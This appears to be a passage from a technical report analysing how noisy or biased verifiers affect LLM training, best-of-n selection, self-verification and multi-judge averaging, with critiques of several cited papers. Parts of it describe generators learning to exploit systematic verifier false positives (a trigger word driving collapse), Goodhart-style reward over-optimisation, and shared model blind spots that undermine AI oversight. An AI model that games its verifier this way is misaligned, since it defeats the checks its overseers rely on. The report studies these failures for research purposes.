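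But a smaller step size lowers the critical value, so zero is the more important threshold. If ρ is negative, every sufficiently small step makes the generator worse on average.

The experiments support Chojecki's prediction for systematic false positives that a generator can learn to exploit. For near-misses, the FPR rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, which reduced J to about zero. Egashira and colleagues didn't measure ρ, but the collapse with "python" suggests that ρ was negative for part of that run.

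The prediction fails for other errors. Random errors keep J constant no matter how far the parameters move. With systematic false negatives, J can rise during training, as it did when the models learned to avoid answers that the verifier classified as English. A single positive γ can't describe all these cases.

J can also rise before it falls. Under the natural-gradient equations, a verifier with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05 starts at J = 0.65. J climbs to about 0.74 as the false negatives disappear, then declines towards zero as the false positives spread. Engineers who checked this verifier only early in training would think it was becoming more reliable.

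Chojecki recommends periodically refreshing or strengthening the verifier to bring ρ back towards 1. Egashira and colleagues tested a related remedy, swapping in a perfect verifier at regular intervals. In the runs that had reached a plateau, doing this every 10 steps removed most of the harm. The "python" run collapsed unless the perfect verifier was used every second step. In most cases the flawed verifier's FPR still rose to 1, because the models learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted everything, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect one.

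## How noisy can a verifier be and still pick the better output?

Verifier scores can also improve results without any training. In best-of-n selection, a system samples n outputs for the same task and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. The generator's parameters stay fixed, so the step size, the curvature and the alignment coefficient ρ don't affect the result. Selection helps if the top-scoring output is better than an average one.

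Selection can work only if the outputs differ in quality. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this condition "improvable generation". A language model that always picks its most probable next token would write the same program 16 times, so no verifier could find a better one.

### Normally distributed scores and errors

Suppose that the true scores of the outputs for one task follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ_S. The verifier adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_e. Verifier scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ_S² + σ_e²), and the highest of n scores exceeds the average score by

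m_n · √(σ_S² + σ_e²)

on average. Here m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Part of that excess comes from lucky errors. For each extra point of verifier score, the expected true score rises by only σ_S²/(σ_S² + σ_e²). Multiplying the two expressions gives

expected gain = m_n · σ_S² / √(σ_S² + σ_e²)

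The table shows the results for σ_S = 1:

| Error σ_e | Chance of ranking two outputs correctly | Verifier score of the best of 16, above average | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 60% | 5.58 | 0.56 |

Selection still helps in the last row, even though the error variance is nine times the variance of the true scores. With normal errors, the expected gain stays above zero at any finite noise level. But as noise grows, the winner's score increasingly overstates the true gain, by a factor of ten in the last row.

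Sampling more outputs is an inefficient way to make up for a noisy verifier, because m_n grows slowly with n. With σ_e = 3, matching the gain in the second row would take about 15,000 outputs. Averaging nine scores for each of the original 16 outputs would give the same gain, if the errors are independent from one scoring to the next.

### Why selection benefits from generation variance

The gain increases with σ_S. At σ_e = 3, raising σ_S from 1 to 2 increases the gain from 0.56 to 1.96. This is consistent with the variance inequality, which counts generation variance as noise, because that variance, σ_G², describes how much the *update* differs from batch to batch, while σ_S² describes how much individual outputs differ in quality. Sampling 64 outputs instead of 16 leaves σ_S² unchanged, but it helps training by cutting σ_G² to a quarter and helps selection by raising m_n from 1.77 to 2.34.

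Training also needs outputs of different quality. Doubling every difference in true score doubles the true gradient. It also quadruples σ_G² if the updater subtracts the average score, so SNR(G) stays the same. The verification noise doesn't change, so SNR(V) quadruples. The curvature doubles, but halving the step size offsets that, so the variance inequality becomes easier to satisfy. Generation variance makes the inequality harder to satisfy only when the length of the true gradient is held fixed.

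### How often is an accepted output correct?

Many verifiers only accept or reject. If a generator's pass rate on a task is p, a share p·TPR of its outputs are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·FPR are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

The unreliable test machine from the earlier example has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. If the generator writes 1,000 programs and 50% are correct, the machine accepts 450 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of accepted programs are correct. If 5% are correct, it accepts 45 correct programs and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of accepted programs are correct.

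Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 9 for this machine. Selection therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, while training with random errors depends on their difference, J. A verifier with a TPR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.01 has a J of only 0.29, but its ratio is 30. At a pass rate of 5%, 61% of the outputs it accepts are correct. It accepts fewer outputs, so the generator has to write about 41 programs per acceptance, compared with 7 for the first machine.

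Sampling until the verifier accepts something can't beat this formula. Each new program is a fresh draw from the same generator, so a program accepted on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one accepted on the first. More attempts only make it more likely that the system returns an answer at all. The table gives the chance of returning a correct program at p = 0.05 and a TPR of 0.9:

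| Attempts allowed | FPR = 0 | FPR = 0.001 | FPR = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 36.9% | 36.7% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 32.1% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the loss from false positives is at most the number of attempts times the false-positive rate. A verifier with a low false-positive rate therefore looks almost perfect over a few attempts, and its ceiling becomes visible only over many.

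Scoring the same output again can raise the ceiling if the errors are random. Two independent passes from the test machine multiply the odds that a program is correct by 81. At a pass rate of 5%, an accepted program is then 81% likely to be correct, and a third pass makes it 97% likely. But rescoring doesn't help with a fixed test suite, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* notes that repeated verifier calls on one output are not independent.

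The same idea works in practice for language models that check each other's answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses a single round of verification to estimate how much rejection sampling (resampling until the verifier accepts) should improve accuracy. Across all 144 pairings of 12 models as solver and verifier, the estimate reliably predicted the measured gain. It predicted the gain better with ten attempts than with three, as expected for an estimate of the maximum gain.

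A verifier also has to beat the majority vote, which returns the most common answer. If each sample has a 60% chance of being correct, a vote among 101 samples returns the correct answer at least 98% of the time. The test machine's accepted answers would be correct only 93% of the time. In tests on questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that no verifier beat the vote once the vote's accuracy exceeded about 87%. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, and it doesn't suit programs, which rarely match exactly.

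### Resampling programs until they pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests as the ground truth. For each model they had at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

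Some of the undetected faults resemble this report's running example. Code Llama 7B wrote a bracket parser that mishandled empty input. Another model converted decimals to whole numbers in a task whose original tests contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For many of these models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single, unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, so no amount of resampling would have let them catch up. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models write more fragile code because they understand the tasks less well. But the formula predicts the same pattern without this explanation, because a lower pass rate reduces the share of correct programs even if the FPR is the same for every model.

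They also found that later acceptances were less reliable than earlier ones. For a single task, reliability is the same at every attempt, but across many tasks the easy ones drop out first. Their mathematical model, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, illustrates this. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a pass rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a pass rate of 13%. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give:

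| Attempt | Tasks still unanswered beforehand | Share of those that are easy | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% | 58% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt has a negative expected value, so the system should stop after two. At twice the harm, one attempt is best, and at ten times, the system shouldn't try at all. In the real samples, with harm at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models tested.

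This calculation ignores the cost of computing, which would lower the limit further. Wrong acceptances increased much more gradually for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

### Choosing a stricter cutoff

A test suite that only passes or fails a program has one TPR and one FPR, but a judge that gives graded scores has a TPR and an FPR for each possible cutoff. The ROC curve plots these TPRs against the FPRs. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-n on a given task depends only on this curve and the generator's pass rate.

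Both methods approach the same ceiling as the cutoff becomes stricter or n grows. The formula for accepted outputs gives this ceiling if TPR/FPR is replaced by the slope of the ROC curve where the FPR approaches zero. If a strict enough cutoff accepts some correct outputs and no wrong ones, the ceiling is 100%.

The judge in the earlier example has normally distributed scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the task has a pass rate of 5%. Correct outputs have a true score of 1 and wrong ones have a true score of 0. This judge is noisier than the generator under the earlier comparison of variances.

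| Cutoff | TPR | FPR | Accepted outputs that are correct | Average outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 4.8% | 51% | 11 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 0.62% | 87% | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.04% | 98% | 39 |

With the strictest of these cutoffs, the judge rejects half of the correct outputs but almost never accepts a wrong one. It can still select well despite being noisier than the generator, as long as the system can generate the extra samples.

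Trials with few samples are a poor guide to which verifier will do best with many, because accuracy depends on the lenient end of the ROC curve when samples are few and on the strict end when they are many. Dorner and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at first, but their results differed noticeably as the number of samples grew. Without further assumptions about the curve, early results are compatible with any eventual accuracy from 0 to 100%.

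In the same experiments, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-n for the same average number of samples, but the difference disappeared as that number grew. Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling has this advantage whenever the ROC curve is concave, meaning that outputs with higher scores are never less likely to be correct.

Training against fixed verdicts has the same ceiling. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the optimal policy produces only accepted outputs, in their original proportions, as the natural gradient did in the earlier example with three programs.

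### When a few errors are enormous

The judge in the last table improves with a stricter cutoff because its errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Another verifier with the same error variance can behave differently if it occasionally makes huge mistakes.

Suppose that one verifier always has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The other scores 99% of outputs perfectly, but the remaining 1% get a normal error with a standard deviation of 10. Both have an error variance of 1. With σ_S = 1, the true gains are approximately:

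| Outputs sampled | Gain with steady errors | Gain with rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.23 |

The second verifier is better for small batches, which often contain no large scoring errors. Among 1,000 outputs, about ten have large scoring errors, and the verifier usually picks the one with the most inflated score, regardless of its quality.

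*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a limiting version of this for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. Suppose a rule accepts only outputs whose verifier score exceeds a cutoff. If the errors are independent of the true scores and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the cutoff eventually returns the average true score of accepted outputs to what it was with no cutoff, because an extremely high verifier score is then almost always the result of a huge error.

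They also prove the opposite for independent errors with very light tails, such as normal errors. If true scores have no upper limit, the average true score of accepted outputs then grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

This second result requires the verifier's error to be independent of the true score. In one counterexample, true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier is exact except on outputs within one point of the average, where its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every true score, but at high cutoffs nearly all accepted outputs are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the cutoff rises, the average true score of accepted outputs approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better of these mediocre outputs need smaller errors to pass. Their main point still holds, since the gain has a limit however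 strict the cutoff.

One study looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. One model, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by another language model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests light-tailed errors, but the test measured scores, not errors, and a sample of that size would probably miss a one-in-a-million mistake. An automated search for high-scoring texts also found no extreme scores, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

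Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safe selection, because real errors are often related to quality. Leo Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 that pushing a reward model's score higher eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this relationship, rather than heavy tails, is the likely explanation.

### Accurate rankings that teach slowly

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. A verifier that scores the best of 16 programs 0.5002 and the others 0.5001 selects as well as one that scores the best 1 and the others 0. In training, however, the size of the difference matters.

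*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows policy-gradient training, however accurately the verifier ranks outputs. Reward variance is the variance of the verifier's scores over the generator's outputs for one task. The minimum time for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as long. The proof assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise does not contribute to the slowdown.

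In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. An existing high-quality reward model stood in for the truth. They also compressed the differences between its scores without changing their order. All scores were on a common scale, and four of the verifiers compare as follows:

| Verifier | Reward variance | Pairs of the generator's outputs ranked correctly |
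|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's own outputs | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 59% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% |
| True score, differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training with the compressed scores improved the true score significantly more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward model worked better than the true score. With longer training, the learned reward models stopped helping sooner, and quality began to fall in some runs.

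After one pass, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with ranking accuracy on the generator's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The exact values mean little because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

If a verifier returns exactly a tenth of the true score, it has no noise and no bias, but ρ is 0.1, so each step gains about a tenth as much as it would with the true score. A step size ten times larger would fix this if there were no KL penalty. A larger step can't help much if the verifier separates only outputs that the generator almost never writes, as in the construction that Razin and colleagues use for their proof. If the scores contain random errors, a larger step magnifies those too.

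Reward variance depends on the generator as well as the verifier, so the best verifier for training one generator may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several Pythia and Llama generators. For every generator, training with the highest-variance reward model produced the largest increase in that reward model's own scores, but the model ranked outputs poorly and did not produce the largest true gains.

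## Can a model check itself, and do more judges help?

The cheapest verifier for a language model is often the model itself, asked in a second prompt whether its answer is correct. Chojecki expects training in this shared-model regime, which he calls diagonal, to fail. His Corollary 4.2, the "Hallucination Barrier", assumes that ρ is close to 1 and that the model is about as noisy as a judge as it is as a generator. If both roles have the same signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, the variance inequality becomes

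2/SNR < 2/(ηL) − 1

He writes that realistic curvatures and step sizes rarely satisfy this, but gives no values for either.

In the running example, with L = 10 and both noise terms equal to 5, the inequality fails at a step size of 0.02, where the noise allowance is 9 and the total noise is 10. It holds at any step size below 0.018. Zero-mean noise can slow training but can't stop it, so the corollary only limits how fast the generator can improve.

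Chojecki also says that the two roles "inherit the same noise". If the two noise terms were identical, they would be correlated, and the total noise would be 20 instead of 10. The largest safe step would then be about 0.0095, which is still above zero.

Sharing parameters also doesn't make generation noise and verification noise equal. For example, a model that always returns the same verdict on the same program has no verification noise, even if the programs it generates vary widely.

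### Shared blind spots

Chojecki gives a better explanation in an earlier remark, warning that a self-judging model inherits its own blind spots and that training may reinforce them. A model that fails to handle empty inputs when it writes a program may also miss them when it reviews the program, and then it passes the crashing program every time. In the earlier example with three programs, a verifier with this kind of error started with ρ at 0.82, and the error eventually made ρ negative. The corollary excludes this problem by setting ρ close to 1.

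An extreme self-judge shows how far ρ can fall. Suppose the model scores each output by its own log probability, log π(y|x), so that it approves of whatever it was likely to write. In the toy case with one correct and one wrong program, the average update is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two scores. The true gradient is p(1 − p), so

ρ = log(p / (1 − p))

This is 1.39 at a pass rate of 80%, zero at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. Training makes the model more confident in its usual answer, which helps on tasks it usually gets right and hurts on the others.

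Rewarding agreement with the model's most common answer has a similar effect. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested this form of self-training on unlabelled test questions. It compared majority votes among 32 answers before and after training, and reported limited but noticeable gains. If each question had its own parameters, this training would only reinforce the existing majority. Some of the gain may therefore come from shared parameters, which let learning on one question carry over to another. Some may also come from close votes, which become less sensitive to chance as the model grows more confident.

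### How well models judge their own answers

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) measured self-selection on 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model wrote eight answers per problem and then picked one itself. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9%, so it missed an available correct answer on 11 problems.

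Jain reports that this model recovered 36% of its sampling headroom, the possible improvement from choosing among the eight answers. If headroom is measured from the accuracy of a single answer, that accuracy was about 35%, and self-judgement added about 7 percentage points despite being unreliable.

Jain also claims that the gap widens as models become better generators, but the evidence comes from only two models. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of its headroom. The gap equals the headroom multiplied by the share the model fails to recover, so a generator with more headroom can have a wider gap even if it judges equally well. Song and colleagues studied several model families and found that, with a suitable checking method, the relative benefit of self-verification rose with pretraining compute.

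Catching few of its own errors doesn't by itself show that a model has a blind spot for them. *Hard2Verify* (2025) asked models to judge individual steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's, as a shared blind spot would predict. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder for any judge to find.

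### Training on self-selected answers

The Hallucination Barrier implies that training on a model's own judgements should stall, yet several experiments have produced gains. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on answers it had generated and checked itself. With eight answers per question and the strongest checking tested, the model's score rose by 10.0 points on the 2026 AIME and by 6.7 points on HMMT, another mathematics competition. These exams are short, so a gain of 10 points on a 30-question exam is only three questions.

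Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, a preprint later published at the ICLR conference, propose equations for such training. They measure the solver by the average negative log probability of a sampled answer, U_s. They measure the verifier by the same quantity for an answer that the model selects from 16 of its own, U_v. Lower values count as more capable. With G = U_s − U_v for the gap, the equations are

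dU_s/dt = −α(kG − c)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − c)

where α, β, k and c are constants and α is larger than β. As the solver catches up with the verifier, the gap shrinks exponentially to c/k and both stop improving. The solver's total improvement is

α/(α − β) · (initial gap − c/k)

For example, suppose the initial gap is 4 and c is zero. If the verifier never improves, the solver improves by 4 and ends at the verifier's starting level. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver improves by 8. These equations include neither noise nor curvature. Training stops because the selected answers are no longer sufficiently better than ordinary ones.

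Sun and colleagues trained several small models for ten rounds. The accuracy of Phi-4-mini rose from 30.3% to 43.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 73.4% to 87.7% on the easier GSM8K. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 36.0% to 49.2% on MATH and from 63.1% to 87.0% on GSM8K. These accuracies were measured on the training questions, although the self-training didn't use the answer key.

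Exponential curves fitted the uncertainty measurements for Phi-4-mini closely, with an R² above 0.9. This modestly supports the theory, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten rounds.

The selection rule also makes it hard to tell what the self-judgement contributed. Among the answers the model scores at 0.5 or higher, the rule picks the one with the highest average log probability per token. The selected answers would tend to have a lower U_v even if the scores were random. Training on them resembles training with the toy judge that rewards its own confidence, which can raise accuracy when the model is already usually right. In tests with many samples, the chance that at least one answer was correct fell slightly after training because the answers had become less varied, which fits this account.

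### What a low-temperature judge changes

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Chojecki suggests using the same model as a generator at a high temperature and as a judge at a low one. In his simplified analysis, each noise variance is proportional to the square of the temperature, so a judge at temperature 0.1 would have a hundredth of the noise variance of a generator at temperature 1. He presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem about real networks.

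If a judge answers "pass" or "fail" with a single token, we can calculate exactly how lowering the temperature affects its verdicts. At temperature T, the odds of "pass" are the original odds raised to the power 1/T. The table shows the chance of a pass for a correct program and for two faulty ones.

| Judge's temperature | Correct program | Faulty program A | Faulty program B |
|---|---|---|---|
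| 1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

Lowering the judge's temperature helps with program B, which the judge now nearly always rejects, but it turns an occasional error on program A into a systematic one. At temperature 1, the correct program scores 0.20 higher than A on average, so training can still favour it. At 0.1, the variance of the verdict on A is 14 times smaller, but the difference in average score is only 0.02, so most of the useful signal is lost.

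Averaging many verdicts at temperature 1 would reduce the noise and keep the difference of 0.20. Using the probability of "pass" as the score would do the same without sampling. Neither method helps with a fault the judge can't detect. If the judge gives a crashing program the same 80% chance of a "pass" as a correct one, its verdicts won't distinguish them at any temperature.

### Teaching a model to see its own errors

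Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* that training a model to solve problems did not correspondingly improve its ability to verify its answers, but training it to verify made it better at solving.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a way to train the checking directly. A model may be unable to find the flaw in a plausible solution on its own, but find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. They therefore use two copies of the same model:

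- The teacher sees the problem, the attempted solution and a reference solution, and writes a verdict with feedback.
- The student sees only the problem and the attempt, and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each verdict and comment.

The student practises on feedback that it writes itself, with an additional reward for correct verdicts. After training, it works without reference solutions.

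The test of the method used a loop where a generator writes a solution and a verifier either accepts it or returns feedback, which the generator uses to revise it. Qwen3-8B was both generator and verifier. It worked on mathematics problems that it solved less than 20% of the time ("Hard") or never in 32 attempts ("Hardest"). On Hard problems, accuracy after up to 20 rounds was 20.6% with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On Hardest problems, accuracy reached 5.5% with the trained verifier, up to twice the result without verifier training.

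The gains were larger on a science benchmark:

| Verifier | Hardest science problems | Hard science problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Same model, untrained | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Same model, trained with reference solutions | 21.0% | 42.4% |

The untrained verifier's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat. Blind spots would produce this pattern, because revision can remove the errors the verifier detects and leave the rest. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained verifier accepted three to five times as many correct solutions.

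Training only on whether the verdict was right helped very little. Comments helped even when Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts. The untrained model's comments raised accuracy on Hard problems by 5.2 points, and the trained model's comments added another 3.2.

They then trained the generator inside this loop, starting from a model that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. The reward was still whether the final answer matched the answer key, so the verifier supplied advice but no reward. Pooled across the two difficulty levels, the results were:

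| Generator training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the model's own untrained feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement in first attempts came from using feedback during training, even when the feedback was the model's own. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of steps gave no gain. The experiment shows that training can correct some of a model's blind spots. It doesn't show that a model can improve on self-assigned scores alone, because the answer key supplied the reward and the stronger verifier was trained with reference solutions.

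### When checking and repairing does harm

If a verifier rejects a correct answer, the revision that follows can make it wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this with four probabilities: the verifier's false-positive rate, its false-negative rate, the probability f that the repairer fixes a wrong answer, and the probability d that it makes a correct one wrong.

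If the current answer is correct with probability q, one more repair changes that probability by

(1 − q)f − qd

Repairing an answer raises expected accuracy only when q, the probability that the answer is already correct, is below f/(f + d). Here f is the share of wrong answers that repairs fix, and d is the share of correct answers they damage. If f is 30% and d is 10%, the threshold is 75%, so an answer that is 80% likely to be correct should be left alone. Repeatedly repairing every answer moves accuracy towards 75%, wherever it starts. The verifier doesn't affect this threshold, but a good one helps the system estimate which side of it an answer is on.

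Wu and colleagues used eight verifier votes per round to estimate q and stopped when another repair was expected to do harm. They also tested a more cautious rule, which replaces the current best answer only if a new one receives at least five more votes. The table gives the share of correct final answers on GSM8K in three settings. In the "stress" settings, they deliberately used a mismatched prompt.

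| Setting | Verifier's J | No repair | Five forced repairs | Stopping rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 8B, stress | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

Their headline gain of 60.6 points, in the second row, is measured against five forced repairs. Compared with no repair, the gain is 2.2 points, and the confidence interval includes zero. In that setting, the rule mainly stopped the system from ruining its own answers. In the favourable setting, where repair worked, stopping early lowered the score by 3 points.

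The Llama verifier's votes hardly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, so the stopping rule kept triggering repairs of good answers. Wu and colleagues also report that a verifier with a J of 0.8 didn't prevent damage under forced repair. This is weak evidence about the value of verification, since forced repair happens regardless of the verdict.

Both rules treat the eight votes as independent given whether the answer is correct. If a judge has a blind spot, eight votes on the same answer repeat one mistake. In the stress runs, 55% of problems had a correct answer that a repair made wrong, and a majority vote accepted 24% of these repairs.

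### Averaging independent judges

Using several judges is the usual remedy for an unreliable one. Chojecki's Theorem 4.7 assumes that each of M judges returns the true score plus a random error with mean zero and variance τ². If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is

(1/M²) · Mτ² = τ²/M

Verification noise is proportional to this variance, so it also falls, from σ_V² to σ_V²/M, and SNR(V) rises in proportion to M.

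Chojecki adds that the largest safe step size "grows linearly with M". This is wrong because extra judges leave the generation noise unchanged. With the squared gradient set to 1, the limit is

η_max = 2ρ / (L(ρ² + σ_G² + σ_V²/M))

The limit grows almost linearly with the number of judges M only while σ_V²/M is much larger than ρ² + σ_G². In the running example, with ρ = 0.8, L = 10 and σ_V² = σ_G² = 5, ten judges raise the limit from 0.0150 to 0.0261. Linear growth would raise it to 0.150, but no number of judges can raise the limit above 0.0284.

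The independence assumption matters more. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation r, the variance of the average is

τ² · (1 + (M − 1)r)/M

so M judges reduce noise only as much as M/(1 + (M − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten judges count as 1.8, and no number of judges can count as more than 2.

| Judges | Largest safe step, independent errors | Largest safe step, correlation 0.5 |
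|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 3 | 0.0219 | 0.0178 |
| 10 | 0.0261 | 0.0191 |
| no limit | 0.0284 | 0.0197 |

This calculation still treats the shared error as random, as it would be if all the judges received the same randomly chosen prompt. Errors that recur whenever the judges score a certain kind of output are bias, and averaging removes none of the bias they share. For example, averaging doesn't help if every judge passes the program that crashes on an empty input.

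### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

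Another of their tests comes closer than these agreement rates to measuring r, the correlation in the formula above. They had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Ten judges with that correlation would count as about 1.5 independent judges. The true correlation may be lower, because any mistake in a human rating appears in every model's error and raises the measured correlation.

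Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement uses the probabilities that two models give to each answer. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. The measure is 0 when the models agree only as much as chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely.

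Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 questions, without giving the judges an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models might both resemble the judges more and deserve higher scores, so the researchers controlled for accuracy, and a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

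Training could exploit the bias of a judge of this kind. The judge would reward the generator for sharing its errors, so the generator could raise its score by becoming more like the judge. Goel and colleagues also report that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities increase.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It gave 15 models multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. The models in this test answered questions rather than judging answers, but a model that would choose a wrong answer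 is likely to accept it as a judge.

### Giving better judges more weight

Even when judges' errors are independent, a simple average of their scores can be no better than the best judge alone. Suppose one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 and two others' have 0.6. The error variances are 0.09, 0.36 and 0.36, so the variance of the simple average is 0.81/9 = 0.09, the same as the first judge's.

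The best weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. Here the first judge gets two thirds of the weight and the others one sixth each, which reduces the variance to 0.06. Weaver, a system by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, applies weighting to collections of weak verifiers.

Engineers can set the weights by comparing each judge's scores with known true scores. Without true scores, they have to infer reliability from something else, such as how often the judges agree. Agreement is a poor guide if several judges make the same mistakes, because they look reliable and can outweigh a judge that scores correctly.

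Questioning one model in different ways can also help. Song and colleagues found that self-improvement worked better when they combined several verification methods. This suggests that a model's errors as a judge depend partly on how it checks, so it can miss different things with two different prompts.

### Does normalising scores within a group reduce noise?

Chojecki's Proposition 4.9 offers another way to reduce verification noise, based on GRPO's normalisation of scores within a group of G outputs. The proposition assumes that the scores are independent of the score function s = ∇ log π, and uses the true mean and standard deviation of the scores instead of estimates from the group. It states that the average squared length of the update is at most

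C · σ_R² / G

where C is a limit on the average of ‖s‖² and σ_R² is the variance of the scores.

The proof gives C/G instead. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation gives them a variance of 1, so σ_R² cancels. For scores between 0 and 1, σ_R² is at most 0.25, so the stated bound is at least four times too small. The stated bound would be correct if GRPO subtracted the average but didn't divide by the standard deviation.

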